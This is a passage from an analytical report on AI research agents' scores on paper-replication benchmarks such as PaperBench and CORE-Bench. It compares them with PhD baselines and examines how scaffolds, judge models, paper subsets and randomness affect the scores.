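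The 26.6% reported for o1 probably comes from the 36-hour runs, since it does not match the 20.0% average of the 12-hour attempts on these papers.

### Newer agents on the same papers

In the introduction to their AiScientist paper, Chen and colleagues contrast 21% for the best earlier agent with 41% for PhDs. The 21% is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average on all 20 papers, while the 41% covers only three. For the same reason, AiScientist's best 20-paper average, 33.73%, doesn't show that the gap with the PhDs' 41.4% has shrunk to less than eight points.

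Chen and colleagues published a score for every paper, which allows a closer comparison. The table below gives their scores on the three papers alongside o1's 12-hour scores from the PaperBench appendix. The averages were calculated for this report and do not appear in either source.

| Subject of the paper | o1 with IterativeAgent, 2025 | GPT-5.5 with Codex, 2026 | GLM-5 with AiScientist, 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash with AiScientist, 2026 |
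|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general method for inference from simulations | 14.8% | 52.9% | 49.5% | 46.3% |
| Reinforcement learning for tasks not known in advance | 31.3% | 14.1% | 29.0% | 35.2% |
| Making language models follow their prompts more closely | 13.9% | 32.3% | 14.8% | 20.1% |
| Average | 20.0% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 33.9% |

All three newer agents still score 7.5 to 10.3 points below the PhDs' 41.4%. GLM-5 has the highest average on all 20 papers but the lowest of the three on the papers the PhDs attempted.

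Most of the improvement over o1 comes from the simulation paper, where the newer agents scored more than three times as high. On the reinforcement-learning paper, o1's 2025 score is higher than GPT-5.5's and GLM-5's.

The main problem with this comparison is that GPT-5.4 graded the newer agents, whereas o3-mini graded o1 and the PhDs. The table understates the agents' progress if GPT-5.4 is the stricter judge, and understates their gap with the PhDs if it is the more lenient one.

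The other differences mostly favor the PhDs. They had up to 48 hours, compared with 24 for the newer agents. The human score is also based on the best of three attempts. If taking the best of three raised Gemini 3 Flash's average by 5.6 points, as it did o1's, the model would score about 39.5%, close to the best PhDs.

Three papers are too few to settle the matter anyway. If the difference between PhDs and an agent varied from paper to paper as much as the one between GLM-5 and GPT-5.5, with a standard deviation of about 9.9 points, the 95% margin of error for three papers would be

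4.30 × 9.9 / √3 ≈ 25 points

A gap of 7.5 points is well within that margin. The 2026 agents probably still trailed the best PhDs on the full benchmark, but these data cannot establish by how much.

### DeepCode's claim to beat the PhDs

*DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, University of Hong Kong, December 2025) reports that its agent surpassed PhD-level experts. The agent scored 75.9% on the three papers, compared with 72.4% for the PhDs.

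DeepCode's score and the PhDs' 72.4% both count only Code Development leaves, which make up 468 of the 732 leaves in the three rubrics. The same work earned the PhDs 41.4% overall, because they did much worse on running experiments and matching results.

DeepCode first turns the paper into a detailed plan for the software. It then writes one file at a time, using short summaries of the earlier files so that code does not fill the model's memory. It can also look up related code, although Li and colleagues blocked the original authors' repositories and known replications. Finally, it runs the program on test data and tries to fix any errors.

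As in other Code-Dev tests, nobody checked whether the finished code could reproduce the papers' results. DeepCode tested its code while writing it, which may have removed many bugs, but those test runs did not count toward the score.

The comparison favors the PhDs in one respect, because their score is the best of three attempts, while DeepCode's is an average of three. The judge was based on o3-mini in both cases, so a change of judge does not complicate this comparison as it does the AiScientist one.

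But DeepCode only had to produce code that the judge would accept, while the PhDs also had to run their experiments and match the published results. This took time they could have spent writing code for more of the paper.

The lead is also small. Li and colleagues report an uncertainty of 4.5 points for DeepCode's score, which is more than its lead of 3.5 points. They also report that DeepCode scored 73.5% across all 20 papers, but human scores exist for only three of them.

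Errors by the judge add to the uncertainty. Starace and colleagues measured o3-mini's grading with an F1 score, which is 1 for perfect grading and falls when a judge passes bad work or fails good work. The model scored 0.94 on Result Match leaves but only 0.72 on Code Development leaves, where random guessing scored 0.45. The judge was therefore least reliable on the one type of leaf DeepCode's claim depends on.

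DeepCode's result is good evidence that an agent could write code that looked about as complete and correct as the best PhDs' code on these papers. It doesn't show that the agent could replicate the papers better than those PhDs could.

By August 2026, three models had Code-Dev scores of about 90%, compared with the PhDs' 72.4%. The models' scores cover all 20 papers and come from a different judge, but the difference is large enough to suggest that agents have overtaken the 2025 PhDs at writing code that satisfies a judge.

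### One researcher's record on 255 papers

PaperBench measures how much of a paper someone replicates within a fixed time. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports one person's success rate with almost no time limit. Raff tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%).

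Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. If a paper claimed that a method was hundreds of times faster, he accepted a speedup of the same order of magnitude. For comparisons between methods, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to agree with the paper. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones, and he judged some results by eye, such as the quality of generated images.

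Salunkhe and colleagues found that the best agent in RECLAIM reproduced 15% of the papers that came without code. This is less than a quarter of Raff's rate, even though RECLAIM requires only one result per paper. But the gap is weak evidence of a difference in skill, because Raff worked under much easier conditions.

He could keep trying as long as he liked, and one successful reproduction took four and a half years of on-and-off work. He also chose papers that interested him, often because he wanted to add their methods to his own software library. Some of these methods were well known, so he could learn about them from lecture notes and other sources.

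Raff could also ask authors for help. He did so for 50 papers and received replies about 26. He reproduced 22 of those 26, but only one of the 24 whose authors did not reply. The replies may not have caused all of this difference, since authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers.

Agents in these benchmarks cannot write to a paper's authors, although PaperBench's addendum partly makes up for this.

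Raff never reproduced a paper that required a cluster of computers, even though he had access to one. PaperBench leaves such papers out, so neither source shows how well people can replicate the field's largest experiments.

One person made all 255 attempts, and another researcher might have had a different success rate. The 63.5% is mainly a reminder that a persistent expert may fail to replicate a third of papers when working without the original code.

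### People working with an agent

Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomized experiment to measure how much an agent helps people rerun the code of papers. Five of the researchers, all with master's degrees in data science, reran the code of 20 papers from machine learning and social science, with and without an agent.

Each person worked on ten papers, five alone and five with Codex CLI running GPT-5.4, for a total of 25 sessions of each kind. At least one person attempted each paper alone, and at least one attempted it with the agent. People working alone could search the web but could not use generative AI, which the PhDs in PaperBench were allowed to use. Every session had a three-hour limit.

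Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long, after adjustment for differences between people and papers. The published standard error of 0.09 most plausibly applies to the logarithm of this ratio. With five participants, the 95% confidence interval would then be about

exp(ln 2.11 ± 2.78 × 0.09), or 1.6 to 2.7

The true speedup was probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with it did.

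In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the person only had to start the software. In one of the other six, the agent spent a long time on an approach that was not working, then suggested another, which succeeded once the person approved it. In another, it made major errors and the person had to redirect it.

The participants found the agent most useful for installing software, which they listed as a benefit in all 25 sessions. According to an analysis of the session logs, the agent at least partly resolved 112 of the 114 obstacles it encountered. People working alone left 11 of 60 unresolved.

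The experiment measured speed better than accuracy. Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers apart from the numbers in the papers, so they could not tell whether a faster session also produced a more accurate result. The participants were co-authors of the study and knew when they were using the agent, which could have affected how hard they worked in each condition. The machine-learning papers had all won awards and may have had better code than most.

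A twofold speedup would not necessarily carry over to replication from scratch. Installing software and finding the right script take up much of the work when the code already exists, but a much smaller share when someone has to write the code.

### What a new PhD baseline would need

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a newer PhD baseline for PaperBench. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a September survey, lists the PhD comparison among tests that researchers ran only once and reports finding no later results. The survey also wrongly attributes the 21% and 27% scores to the same agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21%, and o1 scored 27%.

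The survey describes a more recent comparison that tested new research rather than replication. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on the same open problems as two human teams that were preparing conference papers. It completed a lot of engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers because they made no substantive progress. This suggests that new research remained difficult for the agent.

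Cost may explain why nobody has repeated PaperBench's human baseline. One 48-hour attempt at each of the 20 papers would take 960 hours. This would cost $96,000 at the $100 an hour that Starace and colleagues assume for expert graders, or less if participants weren't paid while their code ran unattended. Running Codex with GPT-5.5 on all 20 papers cost about $660 before grading.

A cheaper first step would be to regrade the original PhD submissions with a current judge, if OpenAI still has the files and shares them. Regrading the three submissions would cost about $125, based on the average of $42 per paper that Chen and colleagues paid. This would remove the largest uncertainty in the comparison with the 2026 agents.

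A fair new baseline would need the same judge, time limit, hardware and rule for choosing among attempts for both people and agents. It would also need many more papers. If the variation between papers were the same as before, using 20 papers would reduce the margin of error from 25 points to about five.

The papers should also be newer than the models' training data, so that agents could not have memorized the authors' code.

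The hardest choice is which AI tools to let the PhDs use. In early 2025, a PhD with ChatGPT still did most of the work. A PhD with a 2026 agent could hand over nearly the whole task, so the result might mainly reflect the agent's ability. Researchers would therefore need to test people without AI, people with a current agent, and the agent alone. They should also grade all three at several points during the attempt, because the o1 comparison had a different winner at six hours than at 48.

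## How much the scaffold changes the result

Changing only the scaffold has moved one model's score by more than 40 points on tests where agents rerun released code. On the full PaperBench, where agents write the code themselves, two different scaffold changes each added about 11 points. Other changes made no difference or lowered the score, and a scaffold that helped one model often hurt another.

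All of these figures come from comparisons of one model on the same tasks in different scaffolds. They exclude GPT-5.5 with Codex on PaperBench because Chen and colleagues ran the model only in Codex.

### BasicAgent and IterativeAgent

Starace and colleagues tested three of their six models in both of PaperBench's original scaffolds, BasicAgent and IterativeAgent, with up to 12 hours per attempt. The last two columns show the scores on two types of leaf, with the BasicAgent score first.

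| Model | Full score, BasicAgent | Full score, IterativeAgent | Change, in points | Code Development leaves | Execution leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 | 19.5% → 43.3% | 5.7% → 4.5% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 | 5.1% → 16.4% | 0.6% → 0.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 | 35.4% → 27.5% | 1.8% → 1.1% |

Switching the scaffold from BasicAgent to IterativeAgent reversed the order of the two best models. Claude went from leading o1 by 7.8 points to trailing it by 8.3 points.

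o1's average rose on all 20 papers, though by anything from 0.2 to 24 points. o3-mini's improvement was less even. Its average on the paper about inferring a simulator's settings jumped from 2% to 45.5%, which accounts for more than a third of its total gain.

Removing the tool for ending an attempt helps a model that tends to quit early, as o1 and o3-mini did. Claude rarely quit early, so this helped it little, and the step-by-step prompts may have disrupted how it worked.

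Starace and colleagues suspect that these prompts happen to suit OpenAI's reasoning models. They also think Claude might have beaten o1 if they had removed the end tool from BasicAgent and changed nothing else. Without that test, nobody can say how much of each model's change in score came from the extra working time and how much from the prompts.

Almost all of the extra work went into writing code. o1 more than doubled its score on Code Development leaves, but it did not improve its Execution score and still matched none of the papers' results.

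### Specialist agents and shared files

AiScientist, the 2026 scaffold from Chen and colleagues, changes how the work is organized, not just how long it lasts. A coordinating agent directs several specialist agents, which pass on what they learn through shared files.

The coordinating agent can use ordinary tools itself or call a specialist with a short instruction. The specialist that studies the paper writes a summary, a list of datasets and training details, a reconstruction of the algorithm, and notes on the older methods and target results. A second specialist turns these into a list of tasks ordered by importance, feasibility and dependencies.

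Another specialist then writes the code and yet another runs the experiments, and each keeps a log. If a training run crashes because the data are in the wrong format, the experiment specialist logs the error and its diagnosis and sends the coordinator a brief summary. The coordinator then calls the coding specialist, which may have no information about the crash but receives an index of the files. The coding specialist opens the experiment log, fixes the format and records the change in its own log, which the experiment specialist can read before the next run.

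Each file has a stated purpose and a list of which agents may write to it and which should read it. Specialists can also start helpers for small jobs, but by default helpers can only read the shared files, which makes it harder for them to damage the project's records.

Chen and colleagues compared AiScientist with both original scaffolds, using the same two models, time limit and judge.

| Model | Scaffold | Full score | Average agent cost per paper |
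|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | BasicAgent | 19.26% | $6.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | IterativeAgent | 20.60% | $27.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | AiScientist | 30.52% | $15.67 |
| GLM-5 | BasicAgent | 22.58% | $4.90 |
| GLM-5 | IterativeAgent | 22.37% | $54.90 |
| GLM-5 | AiScientist | 33.73% | $12.20 |

AiScientist scored 9.92 points above the better of the two original scaffolds with Gemini 3 Flash and 11.15 points above it with GLM-5. It cost about two and a half times as much as BasicAgent but much less than IterativeAgent.

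The results have no error bars, but with each model, AiScientist beat both original scaffolds on all 20 papers. If it were evenly matched with the better of the two on each paper, its chance of winning on all 20 with a given model would be about one in a million. The gain ranged from 0.4 points for Gemini on the paper about explanations in reinforcement learning to 33 points for GLM-5 on the paper about physics equations.

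IterativeAgent, by contrast, no longer helped. GLM-5 cost eleven times as much to run with IterativeAgent as with BasicAgent and scored slightly lower. Both models did better with IterativeAgent on 12 papers and worse on eight, sometimes by a wide margin. On a paper about shrinking language models, for example, Gemini's score fell from 24.5% to 3.1%.

### How much the files contribute

When Chen and colleagues removed the shared files from AiScientist but kept the team of specialists, GLM-5's PaperBench score fell by 6.41 points, to about 27.3%. This was still 4.74 points above BasicAgent's score, so dividing the work among specialists seems to help even without the files.

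If the difference varied between papers as much as the one between GLM-5 and GPT-5.5, the 95% margin of error would be about 4.6 points, so the loss is probably real. However, the files might not add 6.41 points to every scaffold. Chen and colleagues did not report testing a single agent with the same files, and the files may be most useful when several agents need to share information.

The team repeated the test on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions. Without the files, the agent's medal rate fell by 31.82 percentage points, equivalent to seven competitions, but it produced valid entries nearly as often. This fits the idea that the files matter more for improving a first version than for getting it to run.

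When agents had the files, high-scoring PaperBench attempts tended to focus on checking. Without the files, high-scoring attempts needed many more coding and experiment steps than low-scoring ones, possibly because the agents were repeating work that a log would have let them skip.

AiScientist also used more of its steps for coding, experiments and checking than IterativeAgent did. IterativeAgent took many steps too, but fewer of them advanced the replication.

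The time limit could affect comparisons like these. On MLE-Bench Lite, AiScientist improved slowly at first, probably because it spent time on reading and planning. AIDE, an older scaffold, and Codex with GPT-5.5 both improved quickly and then leveled off, while AiScientist kept improving. A test that ended after a few hours could have favored the other two.

### Scaffolds for writing code

Scaffolds can make a larger difference on Code-Dev, where the agent only has to write the code. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* compares PaperBench's two scaffolds with PaperCoder, which follows a fixed workflow to turn a paper into a code repository. It also tests all three with an executable knowledge graph, which supplies working code from related papers.

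| Model | Scaffold | Code-Dev score without the graph | Code-Dev score with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | BasicAgent | 17.9% | 24.6% |
| o3-mini | IterativeAgent | 24.6% | 31.9% |
| o3-mini | PaperCoder | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | IterativeAgent | 27.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | PaperCoder | 52.2% | 60.3% |

PaperCoder's lead over IterativeAgent is about 18 points with o3-mini and 25 points with DeepSeek-R1. The test probably exaggerates this lead somewhat, because BasicAgent and IterativeAgent had only one hour per attempt, compared with 12 hours in OpenAI's original tests. The scores cover just five papers. They are higher than a typical attempt would earn because they count the best of three attempts.

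To build the graph, a language model first identifies the main techniques in the target paper. Software then collects related papers that have public code, excluding the repositories on PaperBench's blacklist. It looks for code that implements each technique, rewrites it as a small module with a test, and repairs the module until it runs. If it finds no code for a technique, it drops it from the graph.

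The agent receives an overview of the paper's techniques while planning and relevant code examples while writing. The examples seem to matter most. Removing them from PaperCoder with o3-mini lowered the score by 4.6 points, compared with 2.1 for removing the overview.

Poorly chosen code examples can hurt replication. When the graph included tidy, rewritten code that had not been checked for relevance, agents copied techniques that resembled the right one but did not belong in the paper. A final check by another language model removed many of the irrelevant examples.

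The graph's benefit also depended heavily on one paper, which studies how a training method makes language models less toxic. The graph raised o3-mini's score on that paper by more than 21 points with every scaffold. On the other four papers, the average gain was only 2.3 points with BasicAgent and 7.8 with PaperCoder.

### CORE-Agent and Claude Code

The best-known scaffold comparison involves rerunning released code. Nicholas Carlini ran four Claude models in Claude Code, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) team ran the same models in CORE-Agent. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists their results for the original 45 tasks.

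| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change, in points | Cost of all tasks, CORE-Agent → Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 | $169 → $87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 | $92 → $68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 | $100 → $66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 | $412 → $332 |

These are all automatic scores, so they leave out the hand corrections that raised Opus 4.5 to 95%.

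Claude Code was cheaper for all four models, but Opus 4.1 scored lower with it. The difference is only four tasks and could easily be due to chance. With the high reasoning setting, Opus 4.1 also scored 42.2% in CORE-Agent, the same as its score in Claude Code.

The Sonnet models' reasoning settings may also differ between scaffolds. Their CORE-Agent scores come from the high setting, but the leaderboard does not list a setting for the Claude Code runs. Sonnet 4.5 scored 37.8% in CORE-Agent at its default setting. Measured from that score, its gain from Claude Code would be about 24 points.

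Only the change for Opus 4.5 is clearly too large to be chance. The standard test for two rates gives

z = (0.778 − 0.422) / √[0.6 × 0.4 × (1/45 + 1/45)] ≈ 3.4

The same calculation gives about 1.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 for Sonnet 4, both below the usual threshold of about 2. A test that matched the results task by task might detect smaller differences.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* offers two possible explanations for the jump, neither of which the HAL team had tested. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

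The result cast doubt on the leaderboard's assumption that different models can be ranked fairly by running them all in one scaffold. If developers train models for their own scaffolds, scores from a shared one may understate some models' abilities more than others'.

### Model against scaffold on the corrected benchmark

Nadgir and colleagues ran three models on CORE-Bench v1.1, each in three scaffolds. One scaffold was OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that works with models from different companies.

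| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex CLI) |

In the table, GPT-5.4 is set to medium reasoning in CORE-Agent and Codex CLI but high reasoning in OpenCode. The Claude models' reasoning settings also differ between scaffolds.

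CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and the worst for GPT-5.4. Time limits are unlikely to explain its 44-point deficit with GPT-5.4, since CORE-Agent had the longer limit.

Moving from CORE-Agent to OpenCode left Opus 4.5's score unchanged, lowered Opus 4.6's by 18 points and raised GPT-5.4's by 33 points. The scaffold's effect therefore depended on the model, and Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the two effects cannot be cleanly separated. The scaffold limits the ways an agent can solve a task, and the model determines how well the agent uses them.

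Scaffolds with equal scores can still differ on many individual tasks. Opus 4.5 passed 32 of 39 tasks in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two scaffolds had different outcomes on 12 tasks. Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one of its three scaffolds, as did GPT-5.4. Some of those successes may be luck, because each agent had three chances at each task, so a user might not reach 100% by choosing the right scaffold for each task.

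According to the logs, the scaffold changed how the agents found answers. Many questions are about a figure, but an agent can often find the number in the program's text output. GPT-5.4 read the answer from an image in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Opus 4.5 did so in 62% of runs in CORE-Agent and 3% in Claude Code.

Agents that read the image succeeded 93% of the time when the original code had run properly, but only about half the time when they fell back on the image after abandoning the code. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to these failed fallbacks.

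CORE-Agent also made agents less likely to fix the authors' code directly. They did so 49% of the time, compared with 82% in Codex CLI. Direct fixes succeeded far more often than rewriting the code.

One task was to find which group of patients had the highest value on a heart measurement. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 missed the right script because it was one folder deeper than the agent had searched. The agent took an answer from an unrelated file and stopped after eight messages. In Codex CLI, the same model found the script, worked around a permissions problem and got the right answer after 56 messages.

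Some model behaviors persisted across scaffolds. In each of three scaffolds, Opus 4.6 computed one value correctly but submitted a rounded version from the figure instead.

Even updating the scaffold's software can change the result. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with Codex CLI version 0.122 than with version 0.130.0, in which the agent ran about a third fewer commands. The name "Codex CLI" therefore doesn't fully describe a scaffold without the version number.

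### METR's test on other tasks

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested developers' own harnesses in February 2026 and did not find them generally much better, although the evidence from CORE-Bench might suggest that they are.

METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. It measured each agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. The tasks mostly involve software and are not paper replications.

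ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated proposal.

To estimate the uncertainty, the researcher repeatedly drew random samples from the results and compared the scaffolds in each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, very close to the 50% expected by chance. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

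Claude Code and Codex may have been at a disadvantage because their developers designed them mainly to work with a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, although no user was there to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its original plan to the end even after the solution turned out to be poor.

To check whether Claude Code needed more tokens, the researcher also raised its limit from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the preliminary result. The test did not include GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for the Codex harness, which might have done better there.

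Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 points on CORE-Bench Hard but produced no measurable gain on these tasks. The difference may be partly due to the tasks and partly due to the scaffolds Claude Code was compared with. ReAct leaves the model largely free to choose an approach, while CORE-Agent seems to have steered some models toward unreliable methods. Much of the gain on CORE-Bench may have come from no longer using CORE-Agent, and another simple scaffold might have produced a similar improvement.

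### Do scaffold gains shrink as models improve?

Some gains from scaffolds have shrunk. IterativeAgent added 11.2 points to o1's score in 2025, but only 1.3 to Gemini 3 Flash's and nothing to GLM-5's in 2026. On Code-Dev, PaperCoder gave o3-mini a large advantage over BasicAgent, but in August 2026 Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0% with BasicAgent alone, so a specialized scaffold could add at most seven points.

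The Claude results on CORE-Bench Hard show the opposite trend. Claude Code raised scores by 13 points for Sonnet 4, 18 for Sonnet 4.5 and 36 for Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.1 does not fit the pattern. On the corrected benchmark, it raised Opus 4.5's score by only eight points. Scores near 100% leave little room for a gap, so the smaller gain does not necessarily mean that the scaffold mattered less. GPT-5.4, a newer model, still failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent and only two in Codex CLI.

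AiScientist's gains are also about as large in points as o1's gain from IterativeAgent, but smaller in proportion. AiScientist raised its two models' scores by almost half, while IterativeAgent raised o1's by 85%.

The purpose of the scaffold may explain these differences. A scaffold that prevents early stopping, or guides a model through writing a repository, becomes less useful once models can keep working and write repositories well without help. A scaffold that keeps a record of a day's experiments addresses a problem that the models of early 2026 still had. A scaffold that pushes an agent toward a bad method can lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's, because the strong model would otherwise have solved more of the tasks.

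AiScientist's two models had similar scores in the original scaffolds, so its results do not show whether stronger models benefit less. Running GPT-5.5 in both BasicAgent and AiScientist would help test this. If the shared files mainly compensate for weaknesses in the model, GPT-5.5 should gain well under ten points from AiScientist.

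## Whether scores from different reports can be compared

In August 2026 Alibaba reported a PaperBench score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Chen and colleagues had reported 29.45% for GPT-5.5, a model a few months older. The difference does not mean that the newer model is three times as good at replicating papers, because Alibaba scored only the code and the two tests also differed in nearly every other condition that affects a score.

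*AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can estimate and control how long they take, reports a third test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 31.8% when the graders ran its code and judged all three types of leaf. This is 59 points below its score in Alibaba's table and only two points above GPT-5.5's.

The 31.8% score comes from nine attempts, so it covers at most nine of the 20 papers. The graders also stopped each script after four hours on an H100, although PaperBench's instructions allow up to seven days on the slower A10. An agent that planned a long run could have lost points.

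### The differences between the two reports

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.5% | GPT-5.5, 29.45% | Evidence about the size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves counted | Code Development only | All three types | At most about 41 points |
| Judge | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | About 7 points between similar judges on another benchmark |
| Scaffold | BasicAgent | Codex | Unknown for these models, about 11 points for some others |
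| Reasoning setting | Maximum | Extra high | Unknown |
| Time limit | 12 hours | 24 hours | Less than 2 points for o1 |
| GPU | Not stated | One H20 | Unknown |
| Runs per paper | Three | Apparently one | About 4 points in either direction |
| Tester | Alibaba | The designers of AiScientist | Unknown |

The limit of 41 points for the leaves comes from the scores of 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 35.4% on the code leaves, almost nothing on the others, and 21.0% overall. With IterativeAgent, o1 earned 43.3% on code and 24.4% overall. These figures imply that code makes up about 55% of the weight in an average rubric. A submission that scored 90.5% on code and failed every other leaf would therefore have a full score of about

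0.55 × 90.5% ≈ 50%

Any success on the other leaves would raise this further. Ignoring those leaves can explain at most about 41 points of the 61-point difference between the two reports, so at least 20 points must come from something else. By the same reasoning, at least 18 points of the 59-point difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores must also come from something else.

o1 scored about the same on code whether or not it also had to run experiments, with 43.3% on the code leaves of the full benchmark and 43.4% on Code-Dev. But o1 seldom got an experiment to work, so a 2026 agent might divide its time differently and write less code on the full benchmark.

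The difference in time limits probably matters little. GPT-5.5 had twice as long, which should have helped it, but o1 gained only 1.6 points when Starace and colleagues tripled its limit to 36 hours.

The testers' interests cannot easily explain the gap either. Alibaba competes with OpenAI, so it had no reason to inflate GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Chen and colleagues were comparing Codex with their own scaffold, so they had less reason to get the most out of Codex. But nobody has measured whether this affected the result.

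### Replacing the judge

A judge's F1 score measures its agreement with human graders:

F1 = 2 × (passes that the judge and the humans share) / (passes by the judge + passes by the humans)

PaperBench's original judge, based on o3-mini, has an F1 of 0.83 for verdicts on single requirements. RECLAIM's judge, Claude Sonnet 5, has an F1 of 0.82 for verdicts on whether an agent had reproduced a paper's main result. To get the RECLAIM figure, Salunkhe and colleagues had three people split the 396 attempts that had started and grade them without seeing the judge's scores.

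Two judges with the same F1 can give the same submission very different scores. Suppose a submission meets 50 of 100 equally weighted requirements. One judge passes all 50 and wrongly passes 20 others. A second judge passes 40 of the 50 and wrongly passes six others. Both have an F1 of 0.83, but the first gives the submission 70% and the second gives it 46%.

Researchers can measure the effect directly by giving the same work to several judges. No one appears to have published such a comparison of PaperBench scores, but there are results from other benchmarks.

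The most relevant comparison of judges is in *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions over several turns of conversation. Three judges scored the same answers from 14 models. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 marked 68.1% of the tasks as passed, GPT-OSS 120B marked 64.3% and GPT-5.5 marked 61.2%. Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models.

Opus 4.6 also judged the code in Alibaba's test, while Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4, an earlier model in the same series as GPT-5.5. If Opus 4.6 were about seven points more lenient on PaperBench too, the choice of judge would account for about a third of the 20 points that remain after allowing for the leaves. But grading research code is a different task, so the difference could be larger or smaller.

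In *MLIRBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about compilers, replacing GPT-5.4 Mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge raised nine models' scores by 1.2 to 6.7 points. The top three models stayed in the same order. Repeating the grading with the original judge changed no model's score by more than 1.15 points, so most of the larger changes came from the new judge rather than chance.

Changing the judge sometimes has little effect on scores. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a test on 22 cybersecurity tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded answers that GPT-5.4 had graded. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of the verdicts, and no model's score changed by more than 0.22 points. At least some of these tasks have answers such as "true" or a single letter, which take little judgment to grade.

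Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study of AI-Researcher, a system that writes whole research papers. In that study, the share of its papers that a judge considered comparable to human work ranged from 13.64% to 81.82%, depending on the judge.

These results suggest that the choice of judge matters more when the question is broad. Starace and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had a single judge, o3-mini, grade one PaperBench submission repeatedly, each time with the requirements merged into a different number of broader ones.

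| Number of requirements the judge graded | Score for the same submission |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 9 | 48% |
| 30 | 30% |
| 90 | 27% |
| 361 (the full rubric) | 25% |

This is only one submission, but it shows that a report has to state which model was the judge and how it used the rubric.

Indirect evidence also suggests that GPT-5.4 is a stricter PaperBench judge than o3-mini. With BasicAgent, GLM-5 scored only 1.6 points more under GPT-5.4 than the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored under o3-mini, despite having more time and a better GPU. Stricter judging could have lowered GLM-5's score, but GLM-5 may also work badly in BasicAgent.

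### Choosing the papers

Alibaba does not mention using a subset of PaperBench, so the choice of papers probably does not contribute to the gap between 90.5% and 29.45%. The choice of papers does affect comparisons with PaperBench-10 and with the nine attempts in *AgentTime*.

The scores that Chen and colleagues published for each paper make it possible to estimate this effect. GPT-5.5's scores on the 20 papers have a standard deviation of 16.6 points. If someone chose n of the papers at random, the average would typically differ from the 20-paper average by

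16.6 / √n × √(1 − n/20)

This gives 3.7 points for ten papers and 8.8 points for three. The nine attempts in *AgentTime* could be one attempt at each of nine papers or, for example, three attempts at each of three. If GPT-5.6 Sol's scores vary as much as GPT-5.5's, the typical error would be about four points with nine papers and nearly nine with three. The two-point difference between the models is therefore too small to show which one is better.

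Using a subset of the papers can also reverse the ranking of two agents. On all 20 papers, GLM-5 with AiScientist leads GPT-5.5 with Codex by 4.3 points. On the ten papers where GPT-5.5 does best relative to GLM-5, it leads by 3.3 points, and on the other ten it trails by 11.8. A random choice of ten papers would put GPT-5.5 ahead only about 3% of the time, but OpenAI chose its ten-paper subset by data size, which could favor some agents.

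Scores on PaperBench-10 can still be compared with one another if the other conditions match, because the ten papers stay the same.

### Chance

An agent's score on the same benchmark varies from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix problems in real software. They ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

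The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Scores still varied when the temperature was set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness. Two attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of the text, and a small early difference could lead to a completely different solution.

PaperBench's average should be less stable because it has far fewer tasks, but more stable because it gives partial credit. Starace and colleagues' results for each run show the combined effect. The averages below cover all 20 papers.

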